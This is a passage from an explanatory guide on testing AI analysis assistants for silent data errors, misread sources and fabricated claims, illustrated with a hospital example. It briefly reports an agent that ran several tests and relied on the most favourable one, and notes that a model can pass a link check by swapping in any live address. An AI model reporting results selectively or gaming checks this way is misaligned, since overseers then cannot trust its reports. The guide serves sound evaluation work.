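Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR to catch such errors while the analysis runs. It records which parts of each file the agent has examined and requires the agent to name the inputs of every operation. It then uses fixed rules to check the operation against what it has recorded about the data. If the agent filters a column for "United States" and the complete list of values is "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the filter and returns the list. It needs the complete list because a value missing from a preview may still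 appear further down. RADAR also blocks a join that has no matching condition and requests one. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR accepts the result, which can be correct, but supplies the values involved. At the hospital, a filter for "Ward 08" in a table that contains "Ward 8" would find no infections and wrongly suggest that the ward had none. This kind of check would flag the mismatch.

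With the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RADAR made 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, compared with DS-STAR's 405. RADAR also failed to deliver an answer only 24 times, compared with DS-STAR's 84, so unanswered tasks do not explain its lower error count. The checks account for only part of the improvement. Silent errors rose to 377 when the researchers switched off the checks, and to 409 when they kept the checks but removed the careful exploration of the files.

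With the checks, mistakes in transforming data, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers, but mistakes in choosing the scope or selection of data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A rule can establish that a value is absent from a column, but not that the agent has chosen the wrong value from those present. For example, if the director asks about infections caught in the hospital and the assistant counts all infections, every operation is valid but the answer is wrong. RADAR also skips a check when it lacks the necessary evidence or does not support the form of the query. Of the answers it delivered, 28% were still silently wrong.

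A second benchmark helps show where analyses go wrong. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) set 104 questions that each required data from at least two databases. They deliberately made the data messy, for example by writing the same identifier differently in different tables or putting a date inside a sentence. GPT-5.5, the best of the three agents in the main test, answered 57% correctly on a single attempt. The scoring was lenient, since a response passed if it contained the right answer, even alongside wrong statements. Stronger models have come out since.

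The researchers defined the types of failure by hand and had GPT-5 classify one failed attempt per question and agent. They then repeated the classification with GPT-5.4:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Judged by GPT-5 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan and right data, but faulty execution | 57% | 44% |
| A plan that could not give the right answer | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data source | 11% | 13% |

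One faulty plan averaged the books' average ratings instead of averaging all the reviews, the same mistake that produced the 4.5 in the ward example. Execution errors were often crude. A search pattern meant to find a publication year matched part of a book's ISBN, and a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". A researcher who reviewed 30 of the attempts fully agreed with GPT-5's judgement on only 20, so the split between bad plans and bad execution is uncertain. Both judges, however, attributed far fewer failures to the wrong data source than to either of the other two causes.

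This seems to contradict Yan and colleagues, who found that scope and selection errors were the most common. A third benchmark, *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026), suggests an explanation. It classified the errors that an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, made on tables published by governments. Only 4.3% of the errors came from choosing the wrong table, but 32.4% came from failing to apply a filter that the question implied, for instance by adding up the rows for "male", "female" and "total" and so counting everybody twice. Another 23.2% were errors in preparing the data, such as reading a date with the day and month reversed or leaving "1,234,567" as text.

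Agents probably tend to find the right table but take the wrong rows from it. The "scope or selection" category covers errors in both steps. A hospital will miss most of these errors if it checks only which file the assistant opened and not which rows it counted.

Warning the system about problems in the data does not help much. When Ma and colleagues removed notes telling the agents how the data had been corrupted, accuracy changed by no more than four percentage points. The notes prevented errors on some questions, because without them the agents never discovered that identifiers were damaged. On another question, an agent dropped a correct answer because of a warning about other questions. It is safer to clean the data, or at least to attach each warning to the column it concerns.

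### Errors and defensible disagreements

Two analysts can reach different results even when neither misreads anything. In a 2018 experiment, 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data to determine whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different but reasonable choices, such as which other player characteristics to account for.

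Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with language models in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the red-card data, and specified the quantity each analysis had to estimate in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited the full record of every run for clear faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

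The runs that passed the audit still disagreed. For example, some found that people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their declared ideology less well, and others found the opposite. The differences came from choices such as how many other variables to include and how to combine surveys from different years. How well the audit separates errors from disagreements depends on the auditor, which here was also one of the four models that produced the analyses. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to evaluate such auditors.

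The wording of the request also affected the results. Prompts ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to telling the model to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. The audit reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. A director who mentions a suspicion about Ward 1 therefore takes a smaller risk than a director who keeps asking for analyses until one confirms it.

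Results can vary even when the prompt stays the same. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse 12 years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The researchers ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Results differed between attempts with identical settings, even at temperature zero. The differences arose mostly in how the models prepared the data, such as how they sorted records, broke ties and handled missing names. Most attempts matched a human analyst's finding of no significant relationship between the number of appointments and the rate of reappointment, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion.

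Cui and Alexander left these details open on purpose, as a manager might when instructing a junior analyst. The models also wrote the code without seeing its results, so an agent that can inspect and correct its work might vary less.

People vary at least as much. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, had three data scientists score the reports of the 29 human teams from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They compared these scores with the ones OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own analyses of the same data. About 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent's analyses scored above 50. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40. Some variation therefore comes from the task, and replacing the model with a person would not remove it.

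In practice, a result is an error if it conflicts with the data or with the question as somebody has stated it. It is a defensible disagreement if the question leaves the choice open and the analyst can justify the choice. Suppose Ward 1 admitted 1,000 patients last quarter and Ward 8 admitted 900. Suppose also that one infection on Ward 1 and three on Ward 8 appeared within 48 hours of admission, so the patients may have brought them in. An analyst could now calculate four reasonable pairs of rates:

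| Infections counted | Divided by | Ward 1 | Ward 8 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 patient-days | 3.0 | 6.0 | Ward 8 |
| Only those after 48 hours | 1,000 patient-days | 2.75 | 4.0 | Ward 8 |
| All | 100 admissions | 1.2 | 1.0 | Ward 1 |
| Only those after 48 hours | 100 admissions | 1.1 | 0.7 | Ward 1 |

Excluding the early infections changes the rates but not the order of the wards. The order depends on the denominator, because patients on Ward 1 stay longer and so have more time to catch an infection. Infections per admission measure a patient's risk over a whole stay, while infections per patient-day measure the risk on a given day. The daily rate is closer to what a director needs when assigning nurses to shifts. Comparing the raw counts of 12 and 9 is wrong either way, because it ignores how many patients each ward had.

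### Testing an analysis

Before the assistant produces anything, the tester should write down the question and the quantity that would answer it. "Which ward has the worst infection problem?" is too vague. A better version would specify infections first detected more than 48 hours after admission, per 1,000 patient-days, from January to March, by the ward where the patient was staying at the time. The tester then has the assistant state what it calculated, in the same terms, and compares the two. Bertran and colleagues offer some evidence that detail helps. When they gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the red-card experiment, the estimates clustered around that team's result.

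Next, a second analyst should recompute the result from the original tables and the written question, without seeing the first analyst's code or answer. The second analyst could be a person with a spreadsheet or a model from another company. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers. Eight wards involve only 16 numbers, so a person can do this quickly. The two analysts should compare the infections and patient-days as well as the final rates, because a faulty method can produce a correct answer by luck. Agreement is weaker evidence if both could have made the same mistake, for example because a column labelled "bed-days" counts available beds instead of occupied ones.

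Invariants are relationships that must hold whatever the data contain, and ordinary software can test them every quarter:

- The infections on the eight wards add up to the total in the infection-control register.
- Joining the infection table to the patient-day table leaves the number of infections unchanged.
- The rate for the whole hospital lies between the lowest and highest ward rates.
- Sorting the rows differently changes nothing.
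- Doubling every infection count doubles every rate.

The first test would expose the 30 laboratory tests counted as infections. The fourth would catch some of the tie-breaking differences that Cui and Alexander found. But the wrong average of 4.5 passes the third test, since it lies between 3 and 6, and an analysis that divides by available bed-days passes all five. Invariants take little effort to check and are worth having, but they can't replace recomputation.

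Another test uses data for which the tester already knows the answer. In the simplest version, the tester builds a table in which Ward 4 has ten infections per 1,000 patient-days and every other ward has two, and checks that the assistant picks out Ward 4. Another version removes any real effect by shuffling the data. The hospital could assign the 21 infections at random to the 5,500 patient-days of Wards 1 and 8, do this many times, and ask the assistant about each version. If the assistant reports a dangerous ward in most of the shuffled tables, it would probably have reported one in the real table regardless of the data.

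Rewolinski and colleagues turned this idea into two formal checks. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and had it answer on a scale from 0 to 100. It analysed each real dataset 100 times, as well as 100 versions with every column shuffled separately so that no relationship between the columns remained. Across the runs, they made small changes that should not matter, such as adding irrelevant columns, renaming columns or stating a belief about the answer.

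The first check asks whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The second measures how far the scores on real and shuffled data overlap:

OVL = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

f is the distribution of scores on the real data, and g is the distribution on the shuffled data. An overlap of zero means the two have nothing in common, and an overlap of one means they are identical. Suppose 10% of the real scores are low, 20% medium and 70% high, while 60% of the shuffled scores are low, 30% medium and 10% high. Adding the smaller share in each band gives 10% + 20% + 10%, or an overlap of 0.4. The researchers required an overlap of less than 0.2.

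Five datasets passed both checks. Five failed both, since the agent's average answer was "no" and often resembled its answers on noise. The remaining dataset, on class size in Californian schools, failed only the second check. Its average score of 55.8 was reliably above 50, but its overlap was 0.28, so the "yes" was hard to distinguish from the agent's answers on shuffled data. A dataset on mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, but passed with an overlap of 0.10. A single run could have produced a "yes" for any of the 11 datasets, including the six that failed at least one check.

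The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship even in shuffled data. In the cases the researchers inspected, it had either misinterpreted statistical significance or run several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Asking a supervising agent for a confidence estimate did not solve the problem. Its estimates of how many of 100 repeat analyses would come out more positive had a rank correlation with the actual results of 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital therefore has to repeat the analysis to find out how stable the result is.

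The number of repeat runs needed depends on how ambiguous the dataset is. Most of the 11 datasets settled into their final category within five runs, but the three most ambiguous needed far more. Passing shows that the agent found something, but not that the effect is large enough to act on. When the researchers compared the real data with data containing a very weak effect instead of none, the red-card and mortgage datasets no longer passed.

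Finally, the tester repeats the analysis with different reasonable choices and reports how much the results vary. The hospital should fix the list of choices and the number of runs in advance, so nobody can stop at a convenient answer. Bertran and colleagues also recommend that analysts publish the exact prompts. Rewolinski and colleagues point out that a full list of variants soon becomes too long to read, so the brief should focus on the choices that could change the decision. For the infections, the brief could include the findings that Ward 8 has the higher rate per patient-day whether or not early infections are counted, and that Ward 1 has the higher rate per admission.

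### Misread documents

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how AI systems report written sources. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025. They found at least one significant issue, which the study defines as something that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% and significant accuracy problems in 20%.

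The 45% includes problems other than misreading, such as missing links and accuracy problems caused by old articles, which count as poor input. The raters also worked for broadcasters with a stake in how assistants use their material. The accuracy of direct quotations is more relevant here. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with its accuracy, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. The 12% still includes quotations that the assistants seem to have invented rather than misread.

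AI assistants can misread documents in several ways. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals agreement as "balanced and fair" to President Zelensky, although the cited article named the right speaker. Perplexity changed the European Parliament's statement that membership criteria "are not up for negotiation" to say that they "remain unmet". ChatGPT also wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the cited article, they reopened it during his appeal. Copilot wrongly implied a causal link between Elon Musk's resignation as an adviser and the dispute over an alleged Nazi salute. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it.

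There is some evidence of improvement. In a smaller BBC study of answers from December 2024, 51% had a significant issue, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in the later round. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but this could be chance, since the two rounds had 362 and 237 answers. The BBC also used paid versions of some assistants in the first round.

The EBU wrote in its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still used the October 2025 figures, which suggests that no newer round was available by then. The assistants have changed a great deal since mid-2025, so the study is more useful for identifying which errors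 to look for than for estimating how common they are now.

At the hospital, a tester can begin with the quotations, using software to search the incident reports for the exact words. A person needs to check any quotation without a match, though the cause may be only a translation or a shortened sentence. A match does not prove that the brief names the right speaker, since the minister's words would have passed this search. If a patient's daughter complained that nobody answered the bell for 40 minutes, and the brief attributes this to the ward manager, the director will mistake a relative's complaint for an admission by staff. The tester should therefore find the speaker of each quotation in the incident report.

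Names and dates need the same treatment, with each date checked against its event. An incident report may give the dates of a fall, the report itself and a later review, so a date can appear in the source and still be wrong in the brief. Putting the events in order also helps catch false causal claims. If a patient fell on Monday and started a sedative on Tuesday, the sedative can't have caused the fall.

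Negations and causal claims take more care to check, because the brief can get them wrong even when every word in it also occurs in the report. The tester can search the report for words such as "no", "not", "denied" and "without" and check that the brief preserves their meaning. The tester also marks every "because", "led to" and "due to" in the brief and looks for a passage in the report that makes the same causal claim, not one that only mentions the two events in neighbouring sentences.

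## Finding fabricated content

A fabricated claim is harder to check than a misreading because there is no source passage to compare it with. The tester has to establish that nothing in the source supports the claim, which can mean searching the whole source. It makes sense to start with checks that take less work. Software can look up whether a cited document exists, and a reader can open the document to see whether it supports the claim. Comparing every claim with everything the system received takes the most work.

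### Why models add unsupported content

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. The source is part of that text, so it strongly affects these probabilities, but so does what the model learned in training. The output doesn't show which of the two produced a given word. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) traces fluent but unsupported statements to this way of generating text.

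Suppose the hospital's assistant has written "Ward 2's medication errors happened mostly at night because of", so an explanation has to come next. If the incident reports don't contain one, the assistant will most likely continue with a reason often given for night-time errors in its training text, such as a shortage of pharmacists.

Training examples can also teach a model to add content. *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* (2022) found that only 61% of the information in discharge summaries came from the inpatient records. Much of the rest came from referral documents and older records. A model trained to write such summaries from the inpatient records alone learns to include details its input lacks, which it has to make up. This probably explains less of the fabrication by current general-purpose models, which learn from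 far more varied text.

A template can have a similar effect, because the model has to fill every field. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system for nurses in Taiwanese hospitals. The model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers instructed it to add no new values and had nurses confirm every note. They still considered the risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. Ordinary software could likewise insert the hospital's counts and rates into the brief.

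### Checking that cited documents exist

The hospital's assistant gives the number of an incident report after each statement in its brief. Software can look up every number in the register within seconds. If the brief cites report 2-0457 but Ward 2's reports end at 2-0431, the assistant invented the citation. The software can also list every name, drug and figure in the brief and search the reports for each one. Many of the figures it can't find will be legitimate totals or rates, which recalculation can confirm, but a drug that appears in no report needs an explanation.

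Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether the web addresses that AI systems cited were real. Their program requested each cited page and, if it did not open, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. If the program found a copy, the page had once existed and the address was stale. If it found none, the researchers counted the address as invented.

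Across ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 3–13% of the addresses were invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the lowest rate, 3.0%, and the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 13.3%. A deep research system searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI's deep research system had a rate of only 3.5%, which shows that long reports don't necessarily contain more invented addresses. All ten systems are from 2025 or earlier, and current rates may be quite different.

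Four of OpenAI's models had no stale addresses, since every address that failed was also missing from the archive. A system that copies addresses from real search results should sometimes return a page that has since disappeared, so Rao and colleagues suspect that these models generated some addresses without taking them from a search. They could not inspect the systems to confirm this.

The archive is incomplete, so this test will count some real pages as invented. Rao and colleagues nevertheless call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that blocked their program. When they opened a sample of those pages in a real browser, nearly all were live, so leaving them out can't have hidden many invented addresses. It is safer to treat the rates as estimates that could be too high or too low.

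Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and had them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of addresses that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses it had already flagged. The tool could not determine whether 10–20% of the final addresses were live, mostly because of paywalls and blocking.

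However, a model can pass this test by replacing a dead address with any live one. The new page may have nothing to do with the claim, and only somebody who reads it will notice.

### Checking that citations support the claims

A cited source can exist but not support the claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, explain why this happens so often. Many systems turn texts into lists of numbers and pick the sources whose numbers are most similar to the claim's, which finds texts on the same topic. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns studies that mention both, whether they found that the treatment works, found that it doesn't, or examined something else. In one case Rasheed and colleagues cite, an AI chemist planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

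Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, checked the citations in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 health questions and used HallOumi, a small open-source model, to compare each cited statement with the pages cited for it. After correcting for HallOumi's mistakes, they estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages did.

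Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation, so a test that covers only citations would miss them. Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate, so checking that a source supports a statement doesn't establish that the statement is true.

A claim that fails the citation check isn't necessarily fabricated, because the support may be in a document that the system read but did not cite. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published in August, developed a method that separates the two. It is designed for deep research systems that divide the work among several agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. For each sentence an agent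 writes, an LLM judge looks only at what that agent received:

1. It extracts every input passage that supports the sentence. If the passages do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It discards passages without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
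4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these no longer support it, the citations are insufficient.

By repeating this backwards from the final report, the method finds the agent that introduced each error. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes, so a tester who counted them all as fabrications would have overstated the number of fabrications about threefold.

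The results also suggest how to build a safer system. Agents that worked on one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of the sampled sentences, compared with 62% when AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a query together. After Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of the researchers' notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points. The hospital's assistant could extract the facts from each incident report separately, keep the report number attached to each fact, and write the brief from the extracts.

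These percentages are approximate. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, the method gave exactly the same label for 76%.

### Checking every claim against the source

Some fabricated claims have no citation, and others have one that looks plausible to a hurried reader. To find them all, a tester has to split the output into claims, search the source for evidence on each one, and decide whether the evidence entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim.

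Suppose the brief states: "Ward 2 had nine medication errors, mostly at night, because of a shortage of night pharmacists." This sentence contains four claims:

| Claim | Closest evidence in the reports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ward 2 had nine medication errors | Nine reports from Ward 2 describe one each | Supported |
| Most of them happened at night | Seven give a time between 10 pm and 6 am | Supported |
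| Ward 2 was short of night pharmacists | One report notes that the night shift was "one nurse short" | Unsupported |
| The shortage caused the errors | None | Unsupported |

An entailment model or an LLM judge can check whether the source supports a claim. An entailment model is a fairly small language model, trained on human-labelled pairs of texts, that returns the probability that one text entails the other. It is cheap to run and works on a laptop. An LLM judge costs more, but it can handle longer passages and output an explanation with its verdict.

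Each of the three steps can fail. When splitting the sentence, a program might extract the first three claims and leave out the causal one, which is the claim most likely to affect the director's decision. It might also write "it caused the errors" as a separate claim, which nobody could check without knowing what "it" refers to.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used Grok 4.1 Fast to split overviews into claims, and two people checked the results for 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, half of them because they made no sense on their own. But the model missed 273 factual claims, about one in six of those in the overviews, and no later check would have caught errors in them. A simple safeguard is to mark the extracted claims in the original text and have someone read what remains unmarked.

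Searching for evidence fails when the program checks too little of the source. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested an entailment model on 2,000 summaries, about half of which contained an error deliberately inserted using ChatGPT. The model received only the first 800 characters of each document, which typically had about 3,500. Its AUROC was 0.567, barely better than guessing. Giving it 1,600 characters raised this to 0.629, but with 3,200 it fell to 0.577 because the text was longer than the model was designed to handle.

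The best result, an AUROC of 0.683, came from cutting the document into pieces and comparing each sentence of the summary with every piece. This took about 20 times as much computing, and the detector was still weak. The same kind of model had an AUROC of 0.795 on short answers to questions, so the length of the material accounts for much of the difficulty. The summaries come from an old test set, and the inserted errors may not resemble the errors that current models make.

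Splitting the source into passages causes errors when a claim depends on several of them. The claim that Ward 2 had nine medication errors is based on nine separate reports. No single report entails it, so an entailment model that checks one report at a time will wrongly flag it. The hospital should use the recalculation test for data to check counts and rates, and claim checking for everything else.

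A judge checking whether a source supports a claim can be too lenient or too strict. A lenient judge might accept "one nurse short" as evidence of a pharmacist shortage, since both concern night staffing. It might also accept a claim because its training data supports it, even though the source doesn't. HallOumi tended to be too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, its judgements differed from those of human coders on 19, and in 16 of those the coders found support it had missed.

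Strict detectors can waste much of a reviewer's time. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 answers that an automatic verifier had flagged. Experts found that 284 (47%) were true hallucinations and 235 were the verifier's mistakes. The rest differed from the reference because of conflicts between sources or versions. Of the items flagged in all four arms of the experiment, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one. A hospital short of reviewers could start with the items that a checker flags repeatedly.

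Most of the confirmed hallucinations slightly altered the guideline, for example by shifting a cut-off value or strengthening a recommendation. In 42% of the distinct cases, the error was in a numerical threshold. Many of these would count as misreadings in the hospital's log.

What counts as support is not always clear. If a report gives a patient's blood pressure as 80/40 and the assistant writes that the patient had low blood pressure, a literal checker may find no match, although any nurse would accept the statement. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that many evaluations of medical notes count such clinical reasoning as fabrication. The objection is fair, but an exemption for inferences would need limits, since the pharmacist shortage is also a kind of inference. The hospital could accept conclusions that follow from a written definition, such as a blood pressure threshold,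 and require direct support for every statement about a cause.

Requiring the judge to quote its evidence makes its mistakes easier to catch. In the method of Hirsch and colleagues, software confirms that each quoted passage appears word for word in the input, and the judge must try again if any passage doesn't. A reviewer can then compare the claim with the quoted passage. This helps only with claims the judge accepts, because when the judge reports that it found no evidence, the reviewer still has to search the source. Claim checking also doesn't detect information that the output leaves out.

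### Claims without an available source

Some claims come from the model's general knowledge. Suppose the assistant adds that bed alarms reduce falls by about 30%. The director can't check this against the incident reports and may not have time to search the medical literature. One option is to ask the model the same question many times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact well, and will probably differ if it hasn't. SelfCheckGPT (2023) introduced this idea for checking whole texts.

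Comparing the wording would be misleading, because "about 30%" and "nearly a third" mean roughly the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues popularised in 2024, measures disagreement in meaning. The tester collects the answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other. The entropy is then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that of ten answers, five put the reduction at about 30%, three at about 10%, and two report no effect:

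| Meaning | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| About 10% | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| No effect | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.030 |

The entropy is about 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers agreed, they would form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be 0 because ln 1 = 0. If all ten differed, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. The tester picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and looks up any claim that scores above it.

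A false answer passes this test if the model gives it consistently. If careful trials found no benefit from bed alarms, but the training text repeats the 30% figure from an old sales brochure, the model will answer "about 30%" ten times out of ten. Its entropy is 0, lower than that of a model that gives the correct answer two times out of ten. The test measures whether the model's answers are stable, and a model can repeat a widespread mistake as consistently as a fact. Asking another company's model helps only if its training text did not contain the same mistake.

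The measure also depends on the grouping. If the entailment step wrongly splits ten equivalent answers into two groups of five because of their wording, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.69 and the claim fails the check. Wrongly grouping answers with different meanings hides real disagreement. A question with several correct answers, such as "Name a cause of falls", also gives a high entropy without any fabrication.

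Repeated sampling works better on one specific question than on a whole summary, because two summaries of the same records can differ just by mentioning different facts. In a study of a hospital record tool, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning, but a tester can't tell from this figure how many of the differences involved fabrication. It is better to turn each doubtful claim into a question and sample several answers to it. Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, plus the cost of comparing them.

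Other methods use data from inside the model. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, on the theory that these are lower when the model is fabricating content. But a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to phrase the sentence. Others train a small classifier, or probe, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, using examples that people have labelled as supported or fabricated.

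Such methods need access to the model's internals, as Faujdar and Kadvani point out, and users don't have that access when a model is available only through a company's servers. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could use these methods. It would still have to test whether a probe trained on, say, trivia questions works on incident reports, and probably retrain it whenever the model changes.

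### How much systems fabricate

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed classification of research agents' failures. The team, from the phone maker OPPO, built FINDER, a set of 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items. Language models and human experts then derived DEFT, a list of 14 types of failure, from about 1,000 reports. The most common type, at 19% of failures, was "strategic content fabrication", meaning professional-sounding terms, methods or references with no factual basis. The classification is based on what the agents produced, so it can't establish the intention that the word "strategic" suggests.

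The next largest type, at 16%, was failing to gather enough outside information. This tended to occur together with fabrication, which fits the idea that a model fills gaps in its material with plausible text, so better searching could prevent some fabrication. Both percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how many reports or claims were fabricated.

Xu and colleagues provide a rate per claim for AI Overviews. Between March and April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an overview. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had Grok compare each one with the full text of the pages that the overview cited. About one claim in nine, or 11.0%, lacked proper support:

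| Finding | Share of claims | Closest kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% | Fabrication |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Misreading |
| The cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% | Poor input |

Xu and colleagues label the claims in the top row "omitted" because the evidence is missing from the pages. They count as fabrications here because the overview added something that the pages don't contain. The researchers did not collect pages from social media or YouTube, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram accounted for about 13% of all citations. Some claims in the 7.0% may well have had support on those pages.

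The rate may also be too low. The splitting step missed about a sixth of the facts. Human reviewers disagreed with only two of the 100 Grok verdicts they checked, but in both cases Grok had overstated the support. Since Grok rated 85% of all claims as clearly supported, even a small rate of such mistakes could hide many unsupported claims, and the reviewers checked only 20 of the "clearly supported" verdicts. Better sources would not solve the problem by themselves, because the credibility of the cited sites had little relation to how well the overviews represented them.

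Agnoli and colleagues found that about 43% of cited statements lacked support, compared with 11% in the other audit, but the two audits used different tests and different searches. Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages attached to it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited. A statement supported only by a page cited elsewhere in the overview would therefore fail the first test but pass the second. More than a third of the overviews in the spring audit answered sports queries, while the autumn audit used long health questions. The higher figure is more relevant to a hospital.

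Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied Epic IP Insights, a tool much closer to the hospital's assistant. It summarises patient records and is part of the record software of a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a summary of their research, an automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual units and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 units in an average summary. The tool used on average only 5.8% of the available notes, which also creates a large risk of omissions.

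Yesil Science counts every flagged unit as fabricated, but physicians did not confirm the flags. They checked the detector on five other summaries, containing 295 units, and agreed with it on 97% of them. If the detector was wrong equally often on the rest, the true fabrication rate could be from about 9% (if all its mistakes were false alarms) to about 15% (if they were all misses). Five summaries are also too few to show that the detector works equally well for different kinds of patients.

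Other clinical studies give much lower figures. According to the medical information service epocrates, physicians in a pilot at Stanford reported made-up content in 2% of cases, missing information in 25% and factual mistakes in 20%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, on primary care in Africa, found "hallucinated" content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). Even that figure includes misreadings, such as one where the system took "FGC" in a nurse's note to mean "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition".

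Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. A rate per claim is lower than a rate per document, because a single fabricated claim is enough for a document to count. If 2% of claims are fabricated and a brief contains 40, the chance of at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%, assuming that the errors are independent. The rate also depends on who or what does the counting. A detector may catch plausible fabrications that a physician overlooks, but a strict one will also flag details that a physician would accept.

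It helps to compare a system's output with the documents people would write without it. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* compared physicians' summaries with those of a language model built into the record software. The model's summaries needed less editing and were about as complete, but they contained more confabulations. A hospital that adopted such a tool to save editing time would need to use some of that time to check for fabrication.

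### Comparing detectors and benchmarks

The studies above validated their detectors in different ways:

| Detector | Test | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| HallOumi (Agnoli and colleagues) | 100 statements from AI Overviews | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (Xu and colleagues) | 100 verdicts on claims from AI Overviews | 98%, or 96% after weighting |
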